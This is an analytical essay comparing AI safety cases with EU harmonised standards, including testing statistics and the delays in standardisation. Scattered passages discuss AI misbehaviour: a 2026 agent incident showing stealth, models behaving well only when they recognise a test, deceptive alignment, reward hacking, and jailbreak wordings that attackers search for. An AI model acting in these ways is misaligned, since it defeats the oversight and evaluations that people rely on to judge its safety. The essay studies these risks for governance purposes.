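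### Why inability arguments lapse

An inability argument depends on a model scoring below a threshold. Once a new model passes the threshold, the developer can no longer make the argument, and more thorough testing will only confirm this. The developer can make a weaker claim, such as that the model still can't raise a junior security worker to the level of an experienced one. The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from complete novices to well-funded states, so the developer can weaken the claim several times. But each time, the developer concedes that the model could help more people do harm, and the risk may stop being acceptable long before the last tier. The developer could instead try to remove the capability, for instance by filtering the training data, but defenders need much of the same knowledge to find and fix flaws.

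The argument can also stop being valid even if the model stays the same. Someone may write better software for running it as an agent, or find a way to train it further. A test result from January may then underestimate what an attacker can do with the same model in June.

Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that safety cases would not rest mainly on inability arguments in the long run, because models would eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Two years later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that such arguments will likely no longer be viable for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

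Three kinds of argument could take over:

- **Control:** the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm, but reliably doesn't, even when it has the chance.
- **Deference:** other AI systems, which the developer has reason to trust, have verified that the model will not cause the harm.

These arguments are harder to support than an inability argument, which requires testers to establish only what the model can do. Trustworthiness depends on how the model will behave, and a capable model might behave well only while it recognises that it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues therefore expected developers to need evidence from inside the model or from its training. They found no well-established methods for any of the three arguments.

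In 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues still knew of no safety case that a developer could supply with a model to show that the model's aims make it safe in any setting. A company that buys access to a model doesn't also get the oversight that the developer's own safety case may depend on. So if the developer can't show that the model itself is either unable to cause serious harm or trustworthy, each customer has to design controls and write a safety case for them.

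### Should the case guide development?

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that most work on AI safety cases uses the term from safety engineering but leaves out much of the method. In their view, researchers take a finished model, test it, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers do test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development rather than because the test aircraft didn't crash. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which shares Habli as a co-author, likewise describes safety cases as covering development, deployment, maintenance and decommissioning.

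The timing of a safety case limits what a developer can still change. Before training, a company can remove texts about weapons from the data, or reject a design whose reasoning people can't read. Once it has paid for training, changing either decision may mean starting again, so the company is more likely to add safeguards around the model it has.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize some safety cases for linking claims to evidence without an argument. In the cyber template's diagram, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks appears directly above three pieces of evidence: monitoring arrangements, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency shutdown plan. The diagram includes no argument for why these would keep the risk acceptable.

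This criticism is fair, and the missing argument matters. A year earlier, Barrett, Fox and colleagues had filled part of the gap, using invented figures. In their version, the company can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They also suppose that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and conclude that an AI-enabled one won't either. Written out, the argument clearly works only if AI-enabled attacks resemble past ones, but the template treats novel attacks separately because they might not.

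In the alternative that Feakins and colleagues propose, risk management starts before training and the safety case records it. The developer tries to eliminate each hazard before it turns to safeguards and residual risk. They take the example of a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon:

1. The developer traces the capability to texts in the training data, which are too numerous to remove completely.
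2. It trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests, but this works imperfectly.
3. It adds deliberative alignment, a kind of training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

They then set out a GSN argument whose top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath this goal are two hazardous events: help with weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The argument covers measures during development, at deployment and after release, with evidence for each.

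This case study illustrates how early decisions can enter the argument, but it covers only two of many hazards and takes its evidence from published research, not from the records of a real model. A record that a developer filtered its data doesn't show that the filter worked, so the developer would still need capability tests like those in the cyber template.

One reply to the criticism is that the researchers it targets already accept the main principle. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer should build the safety case gradually during development, so that safety is part of the design and not "tagged on at the end". An early sketch of the argument would show which safeguards to build into the model and where evidence is missing. The AI Security Institute made a similar point when it introduced *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues,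 2025). Its summary gives the example of engineers consulting an evolving safety case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with stealing from a bank.

They can also reply that AI models differ from aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out. A safety case for AI therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model than one in aviation does. Goemans and colleagues also said that their template was for deployment decisions, and they expected later safety cases to inform decisions about training.

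These replies answer the objection in principle, but they don't show that safety cases have changed how anyone develops a model. The engineers in the bank example are hypothetical, and the cyber template starts with a model that has already been trained. Even if a developer can't predict a model's capabilities, it should still justify the choices it controls, such as its data and training methods.

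The two groups also differ on whether safety cases should eventually turn into standards. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases for the newest models to identify good practice, then write precise rules for later models of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues reject a similar proposal because hard standards are rigid and a safety case is supposed to fit its context. But they do want industry standards for particular hazards, similar to the car industry's graded safety levels. A committee could then decide how much protection a hazard requires, and the developer would still have to argue that its model provides it.

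## What theory says each approach will miss

A standards committee decides what evidence is enough before it has seen the product. Whoever writes a safety case decides after seeing the product, but usually works for the company that wants to sell it. Most of the failures that critics expect from each method follow from these two facts.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Standards began as a response to accidents. As Rushby describes it, investigators worked out what had gone wrong, engineers wrote down practices to prevent it, and later builders documented that they had followed those practices. This protects people as long as new products resemble earlier ones.

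*The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes "normal design", in which engineers apply established methods, from "radical design", in which they lack some established method, perhaps because the technology is untried. Its example of a good standard is a Canadian one for concrete buildings, which requires the concrete in thin shells to have a specified strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. Two laboratories that crush samples from the same batch should agree on whether it passes, and engineers know from theory and experiment how much load such concrete can carry.

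AI is closer to radical design. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that a standard needs stable methods that give consistent results when different people apply them. But a model can answer the same question differently at different times. Its behaviour depends on data that the provider may have obtained from someone else and that may be poorly documented. Small changes in the data can sharply lower its test scores, and models are updated so often that tests done at launch soon apply only to an old version. Suppose that nurses start dictating their notes to a second AI program, which words symptoms in a way the patient-ranking software has never encountered. A committee that wrote its standard before such programs existed would have had no reason to require a test for this.

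Bisconti and Galisai reply that a standard can require AI providers to search for hazards instead of listing the hazards for them. A provider would work through known kinds of failure, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A separate team would attack the system using a collection of threats that the provider updates periodically. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, the provider would release the system in stages and watch for harm.

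This is a good answer, but someone then has to judge whether the search was thorough enough, and that judgment can't be written into the standard in advance. Bisconti and Galisai accept this. Their scheme includes an assurance case (a structured argument; safety cases are one kind), which the provider updates whenever it retrains the model.

A safety case can miss hazards too. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a simplified example of an insulin pump. The argument covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. If someone could also take control of the pump by radio, it could still be dangerous even if the argument about those three hazards were flawless. The advantage of a safety case is that it has to include the claim that its list of hazards is complete, so a reviewer knows to question that claim.

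### Requirements too general to test

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, which roughly means that they keep performing well when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can test this without first deciding which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

Two published studies tested systems that use the same general kind of neural network to detect disease in medical images. One system looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its testers were concerned about deliberate tampering, so they tried six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its testers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and checked whether it still worked on American ones. If a standard only required "appropriate robustness tests", the maker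 of the first system could test it on a new population, ignore tampering, and pass.

Accuracy raises the same problem. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If two people in every thousand had melanoma, a program that always answered "no cancer" would also be right 99.8% of the time while missing every case. A provider has to choose measures of performance, decide how to balance them, find representative data and set a threshold. These choices affect who is harmed by errors, since a program that flags more moles misses fewer cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies.

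Like the JRC, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy to leave such choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the law. Standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgments, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates for so many different uses.

Defenders of standards propose writing them in layers. In Bisconti and Galisai's version, a general standard defines families of tests, and a second document for each sector sets the numbers, such as the share of urgent cases that hospital software must catch. Laboratories testing a model would need their measurements to stay within a stated range, but wouldn't need to get identical outputs. Tamponi and colleagues want a similar structure, plus a public collection of recommended tests to which companies could propose additions.

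Layers would solve much of the problem, but someone has to write them, and Tamponi and colleagues found little sign of sector-specific work on robustness in the committee's plans. The alternative also has a drawback. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and assessors would struggle to compare one company's proof with another's.

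### Good procedures and unsafe products

Maibaum and colleagues say that a good development process at best makes a good product more likely. They think certifiers check the process because it is feasible to do so. Judging the safety of the software itself is much harder, and in 2010 they called it an open research topic. EN 18286 is also about a company's procedures.

A product may be unsafe even if it does exactly what its designers specified. Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that software-related accidents usually come from flawed requirements. The program meets its requirements, but they include something dangerous or omit something essential. Leveson describes a review of a missile defence system that found so many ways to launch by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component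 was working as intended.

Leveson concludes that nobody can certify software as safe by itself, because safety depends on the whole system around it. Bisconti and Galisai make the same point about AI. A program that predicts equipment failures does little harm directly, but engineers may stop trusting it after several false alarms and then ignore a correct one. A standard for the program would cover its predictions but could easily miss how engineers respond to them.

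Process rules still help make other evidence usable. For example, a standard can require the provider to link each hazard to a safeguard and each safeguard to a test. An inspector could then quickly find a hazard that nobody had tested for. But the inspector would need to understand the product to judge whether a test was any good.

### Meeting the minimum

Suppose a standard allows patient-ranking software to misplace one urgent patient in a hundred. A company that gets the rate down to one in a thousand spends more but receives the same presumption of conformity as one that barely passes. Competition then pushes companies towards the limit and towards whichever permitted test is easiest to pass.

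In the 1970s, Britain's Robens committee found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, so they missed chances to reduce risk (summarised in Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Tamponi and colleagues expect vague rules to lead to superficial compliance also, because a company can interpret them in whatever way suits it.

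Maibaum and colleagues find these arguments against prescription "thoroughly unconvincing". Engineers prescribe methods because they have evidence that the methods work, and the rules are deliberately cautious. A firm minimum also allows for differences in skill. A talented team may do better without rules, but the public also has to use what weaker teams build. Maibaum and colleagues do see "some merit" in the argument that prescription makes people treat safety as the regulator's job, but they say it applies throughout engineering and doesn't seem to have caused a real problem.

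Their defence is convincing for concrete, but according to the same presentation, most software standards rest on anecdotes and software engineers have few accepted measures of quality. A minimum protects people only if there is good reason to think products that meet it are safe, and for most uses of AI nobody has yet shown what that level is.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

The best-known objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook the rest. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will probably find reasons to say it is. Leveson warns that someone can always construct an argument for safety, whether or not the system is safe, and therefore opposes basing certification on such arguments. Leveson instead proposes that engineers draw the system as a set of controllers, instructions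 and feedback, then search for ways each control could lead to an accident. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

Wilkinson, who helped regulate British offshore platforms in the decade after the Piper Alpha disaster, replies to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Wilkinson agrees that it is hard to prove a system safe, but says that this is equally true of rules, which in effect promise that whoever follows them will be safe. Wilkinson also agrees that people who write safety cases are biased, and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously.

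Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about accident rates in industries that use safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some of these industries, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson answers that Leveson gave no source for this and that published North Sea data don't support it. Neither can settle this with statistics, because major disasters are rare and many other things affect how often they happen.

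Hawkins accepts that bias is a problem and responds by changing how engineers write the argument. They treat the top claim, such as "the pump is adequately safe for routine use", as something to investigate. After breaking it into smaller claims, they look for defeaters before going on to the next level. Hawkins also keeps the argument about hazards separate from the supporting argument about, say, staff competence. When engineers mix the two, readers can lose track of whether each hazard has been dealt with.

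The method should help an honest author, but the author still works for a company that is waiting to sell the product. Wilkinson's answer deals with that problem, because an offshore regulator can challenge the company from outside. It doesn't carry over well to the most capable AI models, because a company that has signed the EU code of practice can release them without the AI Office's agreement. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this dependence on regulators among four published criticisms of the method.

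MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* repeats Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases can encourage "paper safety". Habli and colleagues say one version of this complaint, that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, is untrue. Defenders often add that a bad safety case is a misuse of the method, but that defence gets weaker with each misuse, as a post on an engineers' mailing list, *Measurement + Control*, observes.

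### Safety cases or risk reports?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applies the worry about bias to AI companies. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt is mainly concerned with what happens when a company can't make a good safety case, and expects that it would very likely carry on anyway. Its researchers would then be under pressure to produce something that made the company look good, and would spend their time looking for reasons why the model is safe instead of signs of danger.

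Greenblatt would have companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and questions the company can't answer. Experts with no financial ties to the company would comment on the report and on anything the company removed from it. The report wouldn't have to conclude how large the risk is.

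The main counterargument, which the post itself gives, is that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If there is little evidence, a failed safety case suggests that the company should stop, whereas a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. The difference matters because the company controls much of the evidence and can choose not to look for more. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that outsiders could force a company to act by pointing out that its safety case was poor. The post suggests including a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

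A reader who commented on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that the format matters so much and predicts that researchers would disclose about the same amount under either name. A respondent quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports a benefit that Greenblatt's argument leaves out. Thinking about how to make a comprehensive safety case led this person to the neglected problem of how to set up a group of AI models that don't all share the same faults.

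The dispute is about how staff would behave, and none of these people offers an experiment. Greenblatt's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that a failed safety case has no consequences. If a regulator could block a release, a company would have a reason to find the weaknesses in its argument before the regulator did.

### Unfamiliar arguments and scarce reviewers

Maibaum and colleagues argue that reviewers of safety cases have little chance to learn what a bad one looks like, because each company chooses its own evidence and argument. A building inspector can learn to recognize a bad concrete floor by checking a hundred of them against the same rules. They predict that regulators won't cope with hundreds of one-off safety cases, and that their decisions will become unpredictable. Templates might help, but probably not enough.

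Rushby supports safety cases but concedes that their arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion likely without proving it. There is no generally accepted way to judge how strong such an argument is, so if two competent reviewers disagree about a safety case, they have no agreed method for deciding who is right.

Wilkinson replies that the arguments vary because the products do. Detailed rules can work for American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a small number of similar designs. Offshore platforms differ in structure, equipment and ownership, so no single set of rules would suit them all. Large AI models may fall somewhere in between. Developers build them in broadly similar ways, which should make templates useful, but customers use them for very different purposes.

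Reviewers are also scarce. Habli and colleagues mention published concerns about a lack of training and a skills imbalance between the people who write safety cases and those who assess them. Wilkinson thinks British and Australian offshore regulators have been effective partly because they have had higher status and pay than their American counterparts. If a proper review of an AI safety case took two experts four weeks, a regulator with ten such experts could handle about 60 cases a year. Every major update to a model might need another review.

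Standards can reduce reviewers' work. Bisconti and Galisai expect assessors to be faster and more consistent if every provider arranges its evidence the same way. The EU also saves reviewers' time by letting most providers of high-risk systems do their own assessments, but this removes the independent check.

### How many tests are enough?

Both methods rely heavily on tests, and a short calculation shows how much a clean test record can prove. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a tester wants to show with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no greater than α. The number of failure-free trials needed is therefore

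*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,740. Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

If one in 1,000 rankings is wrong, an emergency department that sees 200 patients a day would get a wrong ranking about every five days. Counting failures won't work for catastrophes, because supporting the limit of one in ten million per year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues from experience alone would require about 30 million years of comparable use without a disaster.

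The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. AI tests often meet neither condition. If 2,995 test questions are rewordings of 100 basic questions, and the model handles either all versions of a question or none of them, the tester has effectively run 100 trials. These show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Attackers make it even harder to find representative tests. If one wording in a million gets a model to help with a crime, a tester who tries 2,995 random wordings has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. An attacker can keep searching until something works, then post it online for others to use. The tester's sample represents random wordings, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when people choose their wordings deliberately.

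The results also come from one version of the model, so after an update the tester needs a reason to think they still apply. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, and if it does, more trials of the same kind don't help.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* prefers to call an AI safety document a "risk report", because "safety case" in related fields tends to mean rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics. Without such statistics, a standards committee has no better basis for setting its pass mark than a developer has for claiming that its AI is safe enough.

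### When the argument itself is wrong

A developer may calculate a tiny risk by an argument that contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. They were interested in claims that a particle accelerator could not cause a catastrophe. The total risk has two parts:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

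Suppose a safety case concludes that the risk of a disaster is one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case they would put the risk at 1%. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Including the risk if the argument is sound, about one in a million, barely changes the total, so the overall risk is about a hundred times what the safety case claims.

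Almost all the risk in this example comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a billion would hardly change the total. But if reviewers found and fixed enough weaknesses to halve the chance that the argument was unsound, the total would fall by nearly half. The developer could also reduce the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, for example by keeping the ability to switch the model off.

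The same calculation can be applied to a limit of one in ten million. If the risk would be 1% when the argument is unsound, the chance that it is unsound would have to be below one in 100,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument about a new kind of technology.

Standards need the same correction, because a standards committee also relies on an argument, even if the argument is unpublished. A mistake in a standard can affect every product that follows the standard, so it may reach more products than a mistake in one company's safety case. But more people read the standard and have a chance to find the mistake.

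### Combining a standard with a safety case

A regulator could ask for both standards conformity and a safety case, hoping that one would catch what the other missed. If the reasoning behind the standard and the reasoning in the safety case each had a 5% chance of being unsound, and the two were independent, there would be a 0.25% chance that both were unsound.

They are unlikely to be independent, though. If the correlation between the two failures is *r*, and each has probability *q*, the chance that both fail is

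*q*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both arguments are wrong is about 1.7%, almost seven times what it would be if they were independent. If the standard's reasoning is wrong, there is about a one in three chance that the safety case is wrong too. Using both is still better than using one, because a single argument has a 5% chance of being wrong.

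How much a regulator gains from having both arguments therefore depends on how different they are. Suppose the standard for patient-ranking software requires a test on 10,000 past cases, and the company uses the same records as the main evidence in its safety case. If the records include almost no children, neither argument shows that the software is safe for a children's hospital. A supervised trial on the hospital's own wards would be more likely to expose the problem. It would also help if the safety case's reviewers had not helped write the standard.

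The calculation applies only if each argument could show that the product is safe on its own. EN 18286 covers only procedures, so adding it to a safety case makes the company's records more reliable but doesn't provide a second argument for safety.

Engineers also often use a standard as evidence within a safety case. The safety case may then depend on the standard, so a mistake in either can undermine the conclusion. If each has an independent 5% chance of containing a mistake, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one does. A regulator that wants two separate arguments for safety could ask the developer whether its safety case would still hold if the standard were wrong.

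### Putting a number on confidence

The figures of 1%, 5% and 0.3 in these examples are invented. A real safety case would need estimates, and researchers have proposed many ways to make them. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve. In most of them, an analyst rates each piece of evidence and then uses a formula to calculate confidence in the main claim. Graydon and Holloway repeated the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results still made sense.

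They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example they could repeat, and the third had one that didn't suit the purpose. The table gives three of their results, the first two from a single method that rates the support for a claim between 0 and 1.

| Change to the safety case | What one would expect | What the method calculated |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence about one of 21 hazards goes from good to very bad | A serious loss of confidence | Support falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and the case still passes |
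| The analyst merges 19 of those hazards into one, with no change to the system or the evidence | Little or no change | Support falls from 0.77 to 0.08, and the case fails |
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | Confidence in safety collapses | Confidence in safety falls from 90% to 86% |

In the first example, good evidence about twenty hazards hides bad evidence about the remaining one, even though that one could kill someone. The third example is just as troubling, because a reader who barely trusts the list of hazards should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. Another method could give a high rating to a list of hazards written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, if the company had recorded their training.

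Graydon and Holloway accept that such cases may be unusual and that the formulas may work well most of the time, but say that it would take experiments or historical studies to show this. Only two of the twelve methods came with any such evidence, a small experiment with students and a survey of safety experts. Unaided judgement may be no more accurate, but a calculated figure can look more trustworthy than it is.

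In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of a safety case for AI. They separate a claim from the confidence in it. When a weather forecaster predicts sun, the prediction is the claim, and a record of being right on 19 days out of 20 indicates how much confidence it deserves. A developer can make a strong claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", with little confidence, or a weaker claim about the likely damage with more confidence.

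All seven parts of their cyber argument had to be true, so each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole argument to reach 95%. Multiplying the confidence in each part and adding up the doubts both give this figure. With 95% confidence in each part, multiplying gives only 70% overall. They think developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% on questions about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Several different arguments for the same claim might raise overall confidence, for the reason given in the previous section, as long as the arguments don't share the same weakness.

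In some industries, a standard specifies how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues mention ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. No equivalent exists for the most capable AI models, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough. Filling this gap is one way a standard could strengthen safety cases without replacing them.

To make the estimates less subjective, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. They replaced the experts with language models so that others could repeat the process and read the reasoning. Repeatability is useful, but Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable and measure nothing. Language models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement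 among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds.

Barrett and colleagues still recommend estimating confidence, because it makes developers examine each step and shows them which doubts matter most. Releasing a model because its score is above 95% would be a more ambitious use. For that, Graydon and Holloway would want to know whether different analysts get similar scores, whether two reasonable arguments about the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The last question is the hardest to study, because accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety cases confidential.

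## How far standards lag behind AI capability

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on 22 May 2023. It cited the first one, EN 18286, in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, almost 41 months later. The CEN and CENELEC committee was still working on the others.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| 12 July 2024 | The AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
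| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 24 July 2026 | An amendment postponing the high-risk duties appears in the Official Journal |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |
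| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

Official sources give different dates for the extended deadline. The European Parliament's research service gives August 2025, only two months after the Commission revised the request. Slides from the standards committee, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. EN 18286 missed the earlier date by almost a year but would have met the later one, while the other standards missed both.

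The research service also dates the first standard to October 2026, when the Commission cited it. The text was available in July, and BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition on 23 July. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the gap arises because officials start their formal review only after CEN and CENELEC have published a standard. For EN 18286, three months passed between adoption and citation.

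### Why the drafting took so long

The committee started work before it knew exactly what the law would require. The request came nearly 14 months before the final AI Act was published.

The committee's slides attribute the delay to the standards being technically complex and the first of their kind, the time consensus takes, and the many experts who joined without ever having drafted a standard. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods and participation rules. A harder problem, according to Smith, was that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established good practice to write down.

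Some of the delay came from matching standards to the law. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission rejected for quality management, came out in December 2023. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard didn't fully fit the Act. European companies then waited until October 2026 for a cited alternative.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would comment on each draft before its public enquiry. If a draft skipped the final vote, the committee would save any enquiry comments for the next version, which it would start as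 soon as the first was published. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The shortcut saves months but settles the content earlier. If a hospital points out during the enquiry that a robustness test ignores dictated notes, the first version of the standard could appear without the correction, even if everyone agrees with the hospital. Companies that follow that version would still get the presumption of conformity once the Commission cites it. A small drafting group also makes the European Ombudsman's call for openness more important.

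### The 2026 postponement

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and lending, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. According to its preamble, the delay was needed because standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

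Sources also differ on when legislators adopted this amendment. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026, but that must be wrong, because Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the final vote on 16 June. A footnote in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) dates the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July.

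The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know when they have to be ready, but if the remaining standards are late again, the duties will begin before those standards are available.

If CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission takes three months to review them, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have only about eight months before December 2027. In that time, a lender would have to test its software against the new standards, fix any problems it found and complete its documentation.

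Makers of regulated products may have to wait for a second set of standards. The amendment's preamble calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI requirements with those of each product law, such as the medical devices law. The combined standards would build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so the committees can't finish them until the first set is complete.

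The postponement also lets more products avoid the new duties. A company that has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lending program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment. Most AI products change often, which will limit the effect, but the rule gives companies a reason to delay major improvements.

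Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly bought time and left alone what Raposo considers the real problem, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks the duties are reasonable could still agree that the amendment mostly bought time. The extra months help only if the committee uses them to settle how to test AI systems, and changing the date in the law doesn't settle that.

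### Measuring the lag against capability

One way to compare the delay with AI progress is to count how many times capability doubled in the meantime:

number of doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among the more recent models it tested, the doubling time appeared closer to four months.

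| Interval | Months | Doublings at seven months each | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to adoption of EN 18286 | 38 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Request to citation of EN 18286 | 41 | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Publication of the AI Act to citation | 27 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Adoption of EN 18286 to the start of the Annex III duties | 17 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

Over 41 months, task length would grow by a factor of about 58 at the slower doubling rate and about 1,200 at the faster one. If a model could manage ten-minute tasks when the Commission made its request, then by the time the Commission cited the first standard, its successors would manage tasks of almost ten hours at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they would manage tasks of about 200 hours, or five working weeks. These figures are extrapolated from a trend, not measured on any particular model, and the choice of doubling time changes them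 about twentyfold.

Companies waited 41 months for the standard, but its text was newer than that when it appeared, because the committee could revise it until shortly before adoption. The age of the finished text is therefore a better guide to whether its content is out of date. EN 18286 will be 17 months old when the Annex III duties begin, and it will keep ageing until a revised version replaces it.

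Risk doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR measures how difficult a task a model can complete half the time, but patient-ranking software has to be right far more often, on a task that takes a nurse a few minutes. The software may not use one of the most capable models. If it does, a better model may reduce the risk by ranking patients more accurately. The ability to complete longer tasks is more worrying for cyberattacks, which can require many steps, but the danger still depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place.

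The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, has similar limits. It combines the results of many tests into one score, so it covers more skills than METR's measure. The score has no natural zero, so its doubling time would be meaningless. A model's score could also rise because the model got better at mathematics, and a hospital would learn little from that about how the model handles a child with an unusual rash.

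These measures are most relevant to general-purpose models at the frontier, but the Commission had not requested a standard for those models by October 2026. If it made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the Commission would cite the first standard around June 2030, almost five years after the duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. The code of practice covers the gap. It was much faster to write because developers mostly choose and defend their own tests and limits under it.

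### Delays in other European standards

Standards for other technologies have also been late. An EU law on radio equipment requires internet-connected devices, such as smartphones and baby monitors, to meet cybersecurity requirements. The Commission requested standards for these in August 2022 and cited the resulting series, EN 18031, in January 2025, about 30 months later. It had already postponed the requirements from August 2024 to August 2025 because the standards were not ready. Smith notes that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment in the meantime, because they could assess themselves only by following a harmonised standard.

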